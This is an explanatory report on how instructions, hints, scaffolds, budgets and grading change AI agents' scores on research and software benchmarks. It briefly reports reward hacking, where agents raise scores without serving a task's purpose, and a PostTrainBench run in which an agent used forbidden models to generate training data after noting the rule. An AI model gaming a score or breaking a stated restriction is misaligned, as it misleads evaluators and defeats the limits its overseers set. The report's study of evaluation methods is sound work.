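# How task specification and evaluation design affect measured AI performance on open-ended research

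## What separates a benchmark task from open-ended research?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the results. Developers and outside testers use benchmarks to measure what an AI system can do. Some benchmarks now cover research, including AI research, and forecasters watch those closely because AI that could do AI research on its own might greatly speed up AI progress.

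Work is open-ended when whoever does it has to decide what to try, what counts as evidence and when the result is good enough. Researchers normally make these decisions themselves, but benchmark designers make most of them in advance because the answers would otherwise take a lot of work to score. A high score on a research benchmark can therefore mean that the system does research well, or that the designers had already done the part it does badly. Telling which is true requires some knowledge of how the tests work.

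### What a score measures

The systems under test are mostly agents, which are language models that work toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code terminal or a browser. A model by itself only produces text, so engineers add a scaffold, or harness. This software gives the model its tools, memory and instructions, and runs the loop in which it acts, sees the outcome and acts again. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) ran most of their models in a plain scaffold with Python, a command line and simple memory management. The study, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, has all the usual parts of an agent evaluation.

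It used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person no more than a few seconds (picking out the shell script among four files takes three), and the longest take around 30 hours. In one task of about an hour, the worker must write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, the worker must make a tool for simulating trades run thirty times faster. A program scores the output of every task without human judgment.

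METR measured how long the tasks take by having people do them. These human baselines comprise more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours, mostly by professionals with about five years of experience. The recorded length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow person cannot distort much. METR had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

From the human times and the agents' results Kwa and colleagues compute a time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. For each model they fit the curve

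p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. The fit supplies h and β. When t equals h the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the time horizon, while β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15. Those two figures imply a β close to 1 (with natural logarithms), and the same curve then gives the model roughly a one-in-five chance on a four-hour task.

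*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current figures, explains that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can work alone, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

The resulting score depends on the model, the task specification (everything the agent learns beforehand about the goal, the permitted means, the form of the output and the scoring), the scaffold, the budget of time and money, and the grader. A change in any of the last four can move the score even when the model stays the same.

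Kwa and colleagues changed the specification of one task in a way that slowed people down but improved a model's performance. The task was to find a fact in a folder of papers, and the original instructions said it was in "the AR report". In the variant, the instructions were only to look through the folder, and the file names were replaced with meaningless ones. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%, apparently because it had been searching for the literal words "AR report" when the document was named "ARA report".

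The grader matters just as much. METR normally counts a run as a success only if it reaches a threshold near human performance. With partial credit instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon roughly doubles, to nearly two hours. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Hu (2026) rescored ALE-Bench, whose tasks yield a contest score. Those scores separate the ten best agents, but all ten tie when they are graded only on whether they beat the median human.

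*The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a single run that cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human intervention. The task came from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild large software packages from scratch. If the budget had allowed only one day, the tester would presumably have graded unfinished software.

Elicitation is the work evaluators put into prompts, scaffold and budget to get the best performance from a model. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks on it for o1 and for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and much less for the other models. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat their results as a reasonable lower bound.

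### One piece of research, set five ways

Suppose a group trains a small language model twice, once on raw web text and once on the same text with repeated documents removed, and the model trained without the repeats predicts new text better. A task writer could specify at least five different tasks based on this experiment.

The narrowest task is to reproduce the result from the group's own code. The worker receives the code, the data and the published error rate, and must get the same number within some tolerance. The task writer has already chosen the question, the method, the measure and the stopping point. The worker only has to troubleshoot, for example by working out which library version to install or why the program crashes on a particular machine.

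Next, the writer could ask the worker to improve a metric, such as how well a model predicts a fixed sample of text, with eight hours on one graphics processor. The worker now chooses the method. They may remove the duplicates, or ignore them and change the training schedule, and they must divide the eight hours among competing ideas. The writer still defines success by choosing the metric, but even automatic grading requires some judgment. Kwa and colleagues imagine a model that meets every stated condition but takes a minute to produce each token, or fragment of a word. It would score well and be useless. Evaluators call it reward hacking when an agent raises its score in ways that miss the purpose of the task, and METR has people review suspicious runs for it.

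The writer could instead ask the worker to test the hypothesis that repeated documents do harm because the model memorizes them. The worker must then design the experiment and set the standard of evidence. This includes finding a comparison that separates memorization from other explanations, such as the smaller variety of text, and deciding how many repeat runs are enough to rule out luck. There is no longer a target number to grade against, and a well-run experiment may support or contradict the hypothesis, so rewarding a "yes" would not reward good research. This is the largest change in the series because, from here on, somebody has to read the work to grade it.

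If the task is only to find out when repetition in training data does harm, the researcher must also choose the hypotheses, define "harm", and judge when the answer is complete enough to submit. Two capable researchers might return papers with almost nothing in common. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) makes assignments of roughly this kind gradable by settling a few of these decisions in advance. Scientists at US national laboratories each supply an unpublished direction for follow-up research and the conditions that any acceptable paper must meet. Papers are graded against these conditions, which can show that a paper falls short even if nobody knows the right answer in advance. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions.

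Last, the writer could ask the worker to find a question worth answering. The worker must then decide that repetition in training data is more worth studying than anything else. That judgment depends on what other people already know and need, and it may take years to prove right or wrong. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI systems with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Hall and Myers also mention broader analyses of "experimental research taste" that put AI above a human expert baseline, so the result probably depends on which choices the AI has to make in the test.

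### Open-ended work and difficult work

The later assignments are not necessarily harder than the earlier ones. Nearly everyone who tries to improve a heavily studied metric by a large amount may fail, while a modest answer to the question about repetition could be a good student project.

A famous unsolved theorem is the clearest example of a hard task with an exact specification. It may resist mathematicians for decades, but its statement fixes what the worker has to prove, and a proof either holds or fails. The worker is free to choose the method but not the goal. AI systems have been solving such problems at what Hall and Myers call "a remarkable clip". A task with an exact goal can also require new ideas. According to *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), Epoch AI chooses problems for its FrontierMath: Open Problems collection that have a reasonable chance of doing so.

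Some research tasks are easy to do but hard to grade automatically. For example, a competent researcher can write a memo in half an hour that sums up a week of experiments for colleagues. No program can tell whether the researcher picked out the right things, because that depends on what the colleagues were about to do.

Tasks also differ in length, the only one of these properties that time horizons measure directly. Longer tasks tend to be harder and vaguer too, which complicates interpreting the results. Kwa and colleagues, for example, found that their less tidy tasks were also longer. An agent may fail at a six-month project because the project is long, because it is hard, or because nobody has defined success. A single comparison between a benchmark and a real project is not enough to identify the cause.

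### How METR's tasks differ from real work

Kwa and colleagues name five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones. On balance, all five should raise measured performance, although there are counterarguments for two of them.

Automatic scoring is the most important difference. Answers must take a form that a program can check, which removes much of the need to judge what would be valuable. Developers also train models extensively on problems with automatically checkable answers, so models have a further advantage on tests that resemble what they have practiced. One of the paper's main authors concedes, in a note published by METR (2026), that to avoid overestimating real-world performance at all, gradable tasks would have to be more realistic than the laboratories' own training problems, "which is hard". A pass mark, however, can underestimate performance because it gives no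 credit for partial progress. On the eight-hour research tasks, METR's threshold usually scored such progress as zero.

The agents in METR's tests also work alone. This should help them, because they don't have to coordinate with anyone or predict what a competitor will do. But they also can't ask a manager what an instruction means, which would hurt their performance considerably on a vague assignment. METR's instructions are mostly clear, so working alone probably still raises the agents' scores overall.

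Few of the tasks require the worker to ration a scarce resource, whereas a real project may have enough computing power for only one large training run. Mistakes also have mild consequences, partly because METR wanted to keep the human baselines affordable. This probably inflates the measured performance of recent agents in particular. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in time horizons to better recovery from errors, and that skill helps less where a single mistake can decide the outcome, as in chess. Finally, the environment changes only when the agent acts on it, so the agent never has to revise a sound plan because someone else edited the code or changed the data.

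These expectations are about direction and can fail in a particular case, as the renamed files show. They held across the whole set, as agents did worse than task length would predict on tasks with more real-world complications.

A sixth difference is how much context the people compared with the AI have, meaning what experienced staff know about their own code, past bugs and priorities. METR designs its tasks to need little context, and the people who set the baselines had little. When METR tried five real issues from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. An agent with a two-hour horizon is therefore comparable to a new hire or a freelancer with two hours, and an experienced employee might do the same work in a fraction of that time.

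Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, takes this gap as near-proof that METR's human times, and therefore the agents' horizons, are inflated. Witkin also notes that METR recruited the baseline workers largely through its employees' professional contacts and paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness. The criticism is partly right, and anyone who wants to know whether agents can replace experienced staff should discount the published horizons heavily. But the factor of 5 to 18 is likely too large for METR's other tasks, because the five issues came from ordinary work that nobody had designed to be free of context. The workers could also earn bonuses for speed. In addition, METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. The size of the error is unknown, and it may vary with task length, which would affect the trend as well as the level.

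### How much of AI research comes with a measure of success

METR chose tasks that have measures of success, whereas Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) starts from the work people do at leading AI companies. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American occupations that economists use to track automation, but its entry for computer research scientists is too vague to be of much use for AI. Epoch AI therefore drew up its own list of over sixty tasks. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives the list's six categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

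Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it, where 0 means AI adds nothing and 5 means AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. The ratings are subjective, as Epoch AI acknowledges. They also concern automation, so they do not directly show how many tasks have a ready-made measure, but the categories allow a rough sorting.

Run has the most results that can be readily checked. It includes keeping large computing clusters healthy and well used, and keeping the service that answers users' requests stable, both of which an operator can track on a dashboard. Watching a training run for trouble is less clear-cut, because someone must first decide which oddities were real problems. Much of Build is code, which a programmer can at least test. Decide has almost no such checks. One of Epoch AI's examples of a task that needs "taste" is whether to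 scale up a particular recipe for post-training, the refinement of a model after its main training. The company learns whether it chose well only after using the computing power, and it never learns how the rejected option would have done. The memo falls under Communicate. Design and Analyze are in between, like the hypothesis about repeated documents. A reader can find faults in an experiment or an interpretation, but no measurement can establish whether it was good.

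Ready-made measures therefore cover much of two categories and scattered parts of the other four. This describes coverage by kind of work rather than by hours, and building and running things may well fill most of a researcher's week. Eight AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI for an earlier project disagreed widely about the pace of automation, but all expected engineering tasks to drive it over the following five years.

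Benchmarks have focused on work that is easy to measure. Epoch AI observes that most have tested narrowly scoped work such as fixing bugs, solving mathematics problems and writing reports. It criticizes METR's time horizon because the underlying tasks leave out work such as coordinating five projects at once over a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success. AI companies currently divide work between agents and people in a similar way. AISI's *Technical primer*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in November 2026, reports that agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

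## How much does a score change when the instructions say more or less?

More detailed instructions usually raise an agent's score. In one experiment they tripled it, but in others the added detail made agents do worse. Researchers measure the effect by giving one model the same tasks with more or less information. Most of the models they used are now out of date, so the change in a model's score is more useful than the score itself.

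### Details that the tests require

The largest change in score comes from software engineering. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,865 problems from 41 code repositories. In each, an agent must repair or extend an existing program, and its code must pass a set of automatic tests. Every problem has a statement of what should change and why, much like a report filed by a user. Deng and colleagues add a list of requirements and, where the tests need it, an interface that gives the exact names of the functions and classes the tests call. They derive both from the human solution and its tests.

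They then gave two models only the problem statement. On the 731 public problems, with a limit of 50 steps and $2 per problem, GPT-5's success rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%, a drop of about two thirds for each. The gap between the models shrank from 3.2 percentage points with the full instructions to 0.2 with the problem statement alone.

One of the problems comes from Open Library, a project to make a web page for every published book. The problem statement specifies Google Books as a backup source of book information and describes how the program should handle incomplete or ambiguous results. A competent programmer could build the feature from that. The requirements add that one function must be named `stage_from_google_books` and that the backup should run only when a request sets two options. A programmer who chose another name might write a working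 feature and still fail the tests.

Deng and colleagues attribute the whole drop to agents submitting more varied solutions without the additions, and the tests rejecting valid ones. A few arbitrary details would be enough to cause such a drop. If passing the tests depends on three independent choices, and an agent guesses each one right 70% of the time, an otherwise correct solution passes about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34).

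But some of the requirements describe behavior that matters to users. In the Open Library problem, for example, new source identifiers must be added to the existing ones in a record without replacing them. An agent that overwrote the old ones would have made a real mistake. The experiment can't separate such mistakes from wrongly guessed names. Somebody would have to read the rejected code to find out how much of the drop each accounts for.

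Human graders can accept a solution that nobody anticipated, so an experiment that uses them is a useful check. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of office work from 44 occupations. An agent gets a request, often with reference files, and must produce work such as a spreadsheet, report or slide deck. The tasks take professionals about seven hours on average. Experts in the occupation then compare the result with a professional's version, without being told which is which.

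For a harder variant, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, struggling especially to work out the missing context. Vague prompts can therefore lower scores even without strict automatic tests. However, the professionals presumably worked from the full request, so a model might lose to them for choosing a different but reasonable format.

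Instructions can also reveal what graders care about without adding detail about the task. Many of GPT-5's documents had obvious formatting faults. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt telling it to turn its documents into images, look at every page and fix any text that was cut off or overlapping. GPT-5 could already do these checks, but the prompt raised the share of runs in which it did them from 15% to 97%. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate against the professionals rose by 5 percentage points.

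### Hints that contain the solution

In research, a detailed prompt can include the discovery that the agent would otherwise have to make. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, studied this with a public competition to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to a fixed quality in the shortest time. Over 21 successive records, the contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to less than 3. In each of the benchmark's 19 tasks, an agent starts from the program that set one record and tries to match the speed of the next. Its score is the fraction of the speedup that it recovers:

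fraction recovered = (t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_new)

If the old record is 10 minutes, the new one is 8 and the agent reaches 9, it has recovered half.

The agent gets either no hint or a description of what the human contestants changed. The description can be pseudocode (an outline of the change in a form close to code), ordinary prose, a short paper, or some combination of these. Zhao and colleagues tried four models in five scaffolds and ran each task three times in each condition. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speedup on average. The table gives the results with hints in one scaffold, which can branch from its earlier attempts and debug them.

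| Model | Pseudocode | Prose | Short paper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 43% | 17% | 25% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16% | 7% | 20% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 16% | 16% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18% | 14% | 19% | 20% |

o3-mini gained more than twice as much from the pseudocode hint as from the prose one. Both describe the same change, but the pseudocode leaves less to work out between the idea and the program. Adding the other two descriptions to the pseudocode helped only slightly. In a simpler scaffold, which makes separate attempts and keeps the best, adding them lowered o3-mini's recovery from 40% to 24%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that o3-mini uses long prompts poorly. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, did much better with all three hints than with any one alone.

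A hint like this moves the assignment from improving a metric toward reproducing a result. The agent only has to implement an idea that is known to work, so it no longer risks using its whole budget on ideas that don't. The higher score is good evidence of how well o3-mini can implement other people's ideas, but it is not a better measurement of the model's ability to find speedups. A lack of ideas was clearly not the agents' only problem, since even the best ones recovered less than half of the speedup when given the answer.

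### More information can lower the score

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *InnovatorBench* that hints often lower an agent's score, which means that hints do more than save work. The benchmark has 20 tasks taken from published research on language models. An agent receives the code behind a paper with the paper's main idea removed, and it must get the best result it can by any method. A baseline solution scores about 0, and the paper's own solution about 80.

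In a separate experiment, the agent also received a hint that described the paper's solution. One hint, from the 2026 conference version of *InnovatorBench*, gives the formula to apply and the function and file where it belongs. Wu and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher who followed the hints could get about 80% of the score. But Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 24.0 without the hints to 13.9 with them.

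The effect depended on the kind of task. The score rose from 13.0 to 22.7 on tasks about loss functions, which define the error that training tries to reduce, and from 11.6 to 15.1 on designing rewards for reinforcement learning. It fell on the other four kinds of task, with the largest drop, from 22.7 to 1.0, on data augmentation (making extra training data).

Wu and colleagues argue that loss and reward design depend more on exploration, so an agent gains a lot when it can skip the exploration. On the data tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 earned moderate scores without the hint by using simple methods of its own. The hint led it to try the paper's method instead, but it made small programming errors that ruined the result. This explanation is plausible, but the twenty tasks are split among six kinds, with only about three of each, so one or two failed runs can change the average for a kind a lot.

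Zhao and colleagues saw something similar on the speedrunning tasks. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it wrote faulty code when it tried the changes described. One record relied on FlexAttention, a software module that may have been too new to appear in the models' training data. To test whether missing knowledge was the obstacle, they added documentation with examples of its use. The fraction recovered fell from 10% to 6% for o3-mini and from 9% to 7% for R1. The differences are small, but there is no sign that the documentation helped.

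More recent models can also gain little from good advice. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), three models current in the middle of that year repeatedly played the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure and complicated card-based game. An expert had achieved 20 of the 21 possible objectives. Epoch AI then gave the models a guide with all the tactical and strategic advice that one experienced player could think of. This raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, depending on the model, and left them far behind the expert.

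The models' ordinary play suggests a reason. In this game, fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round and random play takes 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1. To limit fatigue, the player must judge in every round which threats to deal with first and which cards to use on them. A guide can explain why this matters, but the player still has to make each decision correctly.

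The small gain was partly due to how Epoch AI wrote the guide. Later that July, it wrote a new guide that recommends a specific deck and lists the steps to follow for a high score, which had a larger effect. According to the benchmark's current page, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the same update changed the scoring from an average over the last playthroughs to the better of the final two, so the two gains are not strictly comparable. Still, the larger gain fits the o3-mini result, where pseudocode helped much more than prose. Models get the most out of instructions that are nearly a finished plan, but a score earned by following such instructions is little evidence of whether the model could have made the plan itself.

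### What a worker could find out or ask

When a prompt leaves something out, a worker may be able to find it in the files or ask whoever set the task. Otherwise, the worker has to guess.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents ask for missing information. It used the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of real bugs and feature requests. GPT-4o summarized each problem's description, leaving out enough detail that an agent should not be able to solve the problem from the summary. Agents received either the full description and the developers' discussion of it, only the summary, or the summary and a simulated user they had to question. GPT-4o also played the user, which had the full description and had to answer "I don't have that information" when asked for anything not in it.

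All six models solved more problems when they asked questions than when they worked from the summary alone, with a relative gain of up to 74%. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had when given full information, while Llama 3.1 70B, a weaker model, reached 54% of its own.

In that experiment the instructions required models to ask questions, because they hardly ever asked otherwise. Vijayvargiya and colleagues then made questions optional and gave each agent either the full description or the summary. When the prompt said only to ask if something was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the tasks where it had the summary. This fell to 18% when the prompt called questions critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder, which solves about as many of the original problems as Claude Sonnet 4, never asked a question under any of the three wordings tried. Much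 of the drop in score from vague instructions may therefore come from models not asking questions, which a test cannot detect if it gives them no user to ask.

The simulated user also knew which files needed changing. An agent can find this out by searching the code, so asking mostly saves it work. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the problems where it asked for the files and 38% of those where it didn't. For its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 67% and 61%. The models chose when to ask, so part of each gap may come from differences between the problems. But the smaller gap fits a model that has become better at searching code. The two Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 learned roughly as much from about four questions per problem as Qwen 3 Coder did from six.

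Real assignments are probably easier than these summaries in one way, because even a careless bug report often includes an error message or a few lines of code, and GPT-4o removed most of those. They are probably harder in another, because real users may be slower to reply or less clear than a program that has the complete answer.

If a hidden test calls a function whose name appears nowhere in the code, and the agent has nobody to ask, it can only guess the name or remember it from training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports evidence that models which had seen the benchmark's problems were more likely to succeed, because they had information that the underspecified tests required. It can be hard to tell whether a model remembered an answer or worked it out from general knowledge. Qwen 3 Coder solved one of the shortened problems, about how to read two-digit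 years, by recalling internet standards and correctly assuming which rule the program should follow, but Vijayvargiya and colleagues could not rule out that it had seen the answer. Leaving out facts that nobody could infer therefore rewards luck and memory, and it is a poor test of how an agent handles an open question.

### Do detailed prompts inflate scores?

Detailed prompts don't necessarily make AI systems look more capable than they are, because people don't work from one vague sentence either. Managers explain what they want, point to the data and answer questions, so a test without this help is harder than the job.

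GDPval has some evidence for the reply. The experts who graded the work also rated the prompts, and judged 89% of them about as clear and detailed as real instructions in their occupation, 8% too vague and less than 3% too detailed. But they were rating finished prompts, which had gone through five human reviews on average and been revised by their writers. The ratings show that GDPval prompts resemble good written requests in these occupations, but not how often work arrives with such a request. Patwardhan and colleagues say that in real life it often takes effort to figure out what to work on.

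It is better to judge a detail by whether the person who set the task could have supplied it before anyone had done the work. A manager usually knows the purpose, the deadline, where the data is and who will read the report. If another team's program has to call a new function, the manager may also know the name that function must have. Including such details makes a test more realistic, and the higher score that results doesn't overstate the AI's ability.

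The hints in the two research benchmarks fail this test, because Zhao and colleagues took theirs from the next record and Wu and colleagues took theirs from the published paper. Many of the requirements in SWE-bench Pro also fail, because its makers worked backward from a finished solution. In software, such requirements may mostly correct the grading. A colleague who preferred another function name would ask for the change and get it in a minute, so GPT-5's performance on an ordinary software assignment probably lies somewhere between the 8.4% and the 25.9%.

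In research the problem is more serious, since the missing details are often what the researcher is supposed to discover. Even a task without hints can reveal some of them. One InnovatorBench description states that in reinforcement learning a language model's outputs often become too predictable early in training. The agent must then find a method that prevents this, and the description lists the metrics used for scoring. An agent that does well has found a remedy for a problem that the task writer had already identified.

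It is less clear how much the newest models still depend on detailed instructions. The experiments with SWE-bench Pro, GDPval and the speedrun all used models from 2025 or earlier, and the best evidence from 2026 comes from the board game. Since August, Epoch AI's instructions have stated more clearly that agents must discover the 21 objectives for themselves. GPT-6 Astra nevertheless plays better than the median human on average, without a strategy guide. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 5 more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two. That is more than the models of early summer gained from the original guide, although the scoring changed in between. Newer agents may therefore need less advice on tasks they can repeat. Repetition helps less on a research project that takes months and will only be done once, and an agent cannot learn from practice what a colleague meant by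 a vague request.

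## How much of a score comes from the scaffold and the budget?

The same model can score two or three times as high in one scaffold as in another. Yet some elaborate scaffolds do no better than a plain loop, and a larger reasoning budget sometimes makes the result worse. Scaffolds tend to help most when they supply something the model would otherwise lack, such as a record of its earlier thinking.

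### What a scaffold does

The simplest scaffolds do little more than run a loop in which the model acts and sees the outcome. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes ReAct, one of METR's two default scaffolds, as this kind of loop. Other scaffolds add parts to the loop.

Tools limit what a model can do. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one graphics processor to train a raw language model to do well on a chosen test. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 started training on 203,178 examples and hit a time limit with the job 38% done. It used a small clock program to see that just under four hours remained, and cut the data to 20,000 examples. The finished model solved 37% of the programming problems it was tested on, up from none before training. Without the clock program, the agent might have started another job that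 was too long.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When the history of a run exceeds that limit, the scaffold can drop the oldest messages or have the model continue from a summary it writes, which is called compaction. Either method can lose important information. Two and a half hours into a PostTrainBench run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it must not use OpenAI's models to generate training data. At about hour seven, after many failed attempts, it used them for that purpose. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text available to the model.

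Planning usually means prompting the model to keep a to-do list, which helps it keep track of a long task but can also make it rigid. METR saw this rigidity in Claude Opus 4.5 when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. The model followed a four-step plan to the end, realized at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it instead of trying another approach.

Sub-agents are additional copies of the model with their own instructions and memory. A sub-agent can search a large body of code and report back without filling up the main agent's memory. METR's other default scaffold, Triframe, uses sub-agents before every action. One advises, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The software then carries out the highest-rated proposal.

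In self-review, an agent tests or criticizes its work before submitting it. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help them read the logs of 1,634 runs on three benchmarks. Agents that explicitly checked their results, for example by writing tests, were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Some of this difference may be because easy tasks are also easier to check.

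Finally, a scaffold can restart an agent that stops too soon. On PostTrainBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within two or three hours, though they were allowed ten. When Rank and colleagues allowed twenty hours, agents often stopped before ten. In some later runs with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, a person told the agent to continue each time it stopped early, which a scaffold could easily do automatically. Without such prompting, the score partly measures how early the model tends to stop.

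### Choosing what to edit and how to edit it

A scaffold can also return to an earlier attempt and branch off from it. AIRA-dojo, a research agent by Toledo and colleagues (2025), does this on Kaggle machine-learning competitions. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes AIRA-dojo as designed to separate the sources of an agent's gains, including its operators and its search strategy.

The operators are the kinds of edit the agent can make. *DrugSAGE* (2026) lists four of them: draft a new program, improve one, debug one, or analyze one. The search strategy decides which earlier program to edit next. AIRA-dojo uses a tree search that, as *FML-bench* (2026) describes it, rates each program by the average score of the attempts in its branch. In the standard form of this method, the search favors the program with the highest value of

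average score + c · √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the search has visited that program, N is the number of times it has visited the program's parent, and c sets the weight on exploring. The second term is large for programs the search has neglected, so it keeps returning to them even if the first results were mediocre.

The search and the edits are separate, so a tester can change one and keep the other. If the debug step rarely fixes a broken program, even a better search will mostly have broken programs to choose from. The remedy in that case is a better debugging prompt or a better model.

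*MARS* (2026) ran the AIRA-dojo scaffold with two models under the same conditions. The scaffold won a medal in 20.0% of attempts with Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 31.1% with Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On the competition benchmark's official leaderboard, another scaffold reached 33.3% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Changing the scaffold may therefore raise a score as much as moving to a newer generation of model, although the leaderboard run used a different environment and may have had other advantages.

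### ARC-AGI-3

The clearest case of a scaffold hiding an ability comes from the puzzle games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes AI benchmarks. Each game is played on a grid of colored cells. The agent learns from the prompt only that it is playing a game and that the goal is to win, so it must experiment to find out the rules and what counts as winning. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

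An agent that completes a level scores (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a typical successful person needed and a is the number the agent took. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for taking fewer actions than the person.

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8% in the standard scaffold. The low score puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of it to how the scaffold handled memory. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed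 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old moves. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. The 7.8% comes from a different, semi-private set of games, so comparing it with the 38.3% would exaggerate the effect. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

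ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. The table gives scores and costs on the semi-private games by reasoning setting, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
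| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

At low effort, the same model scores poorly in the standard scaffold, where it must decide what to write down for its next turn, and nearly perfectly in the scaffold that carries its reasoning over. Effort makes a large difference in the standard scaffold and almost none in the other. The scaffold that carries reasoning over also cost less at every level of effort.

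### Results on research tasks

CORE-Bench is closer to research, since agents get the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce some of its results. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the scaffold Kapoor and colleagues used for this benchmark. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post from the same team, reports 78% in Claude Code, and 95% after the team corrected grading errors. The Claude Code run cost $87, compared with $169 for the CORE-Agent run.

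The older Opus 4.1 scored higher in CORE-Agent (51%) than in Claude Code (42%). A tester who used only CORE-Agent would have concluded that the newer model was worse at reproducing papers. The team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weak models but hinder strong ones. The second explanation would fit the experiments in which hints lowered scores.

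The gap can be just as large when the agent has to train a model. On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI, and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold. The raw models score 7.5% before any training, so the agent appeared to achieve almost nothing in OpenCode. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17% in both OpenCode and Claude Code. Rank and colleagues ran the OpenCode versions only once, but chance is unlikely to explain a 12-point gap.

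Agents have improved a lot on this benchmark since then. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 36.5% when it trained one of the four raw models, while the version released by that model's developer scored 44.8%. Other groups have raised scores by adding to the scaffold. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) mentions one scaffold that records reusable evidence from past attempts and another that lays out planning, data preparation and training as explicit workflows.

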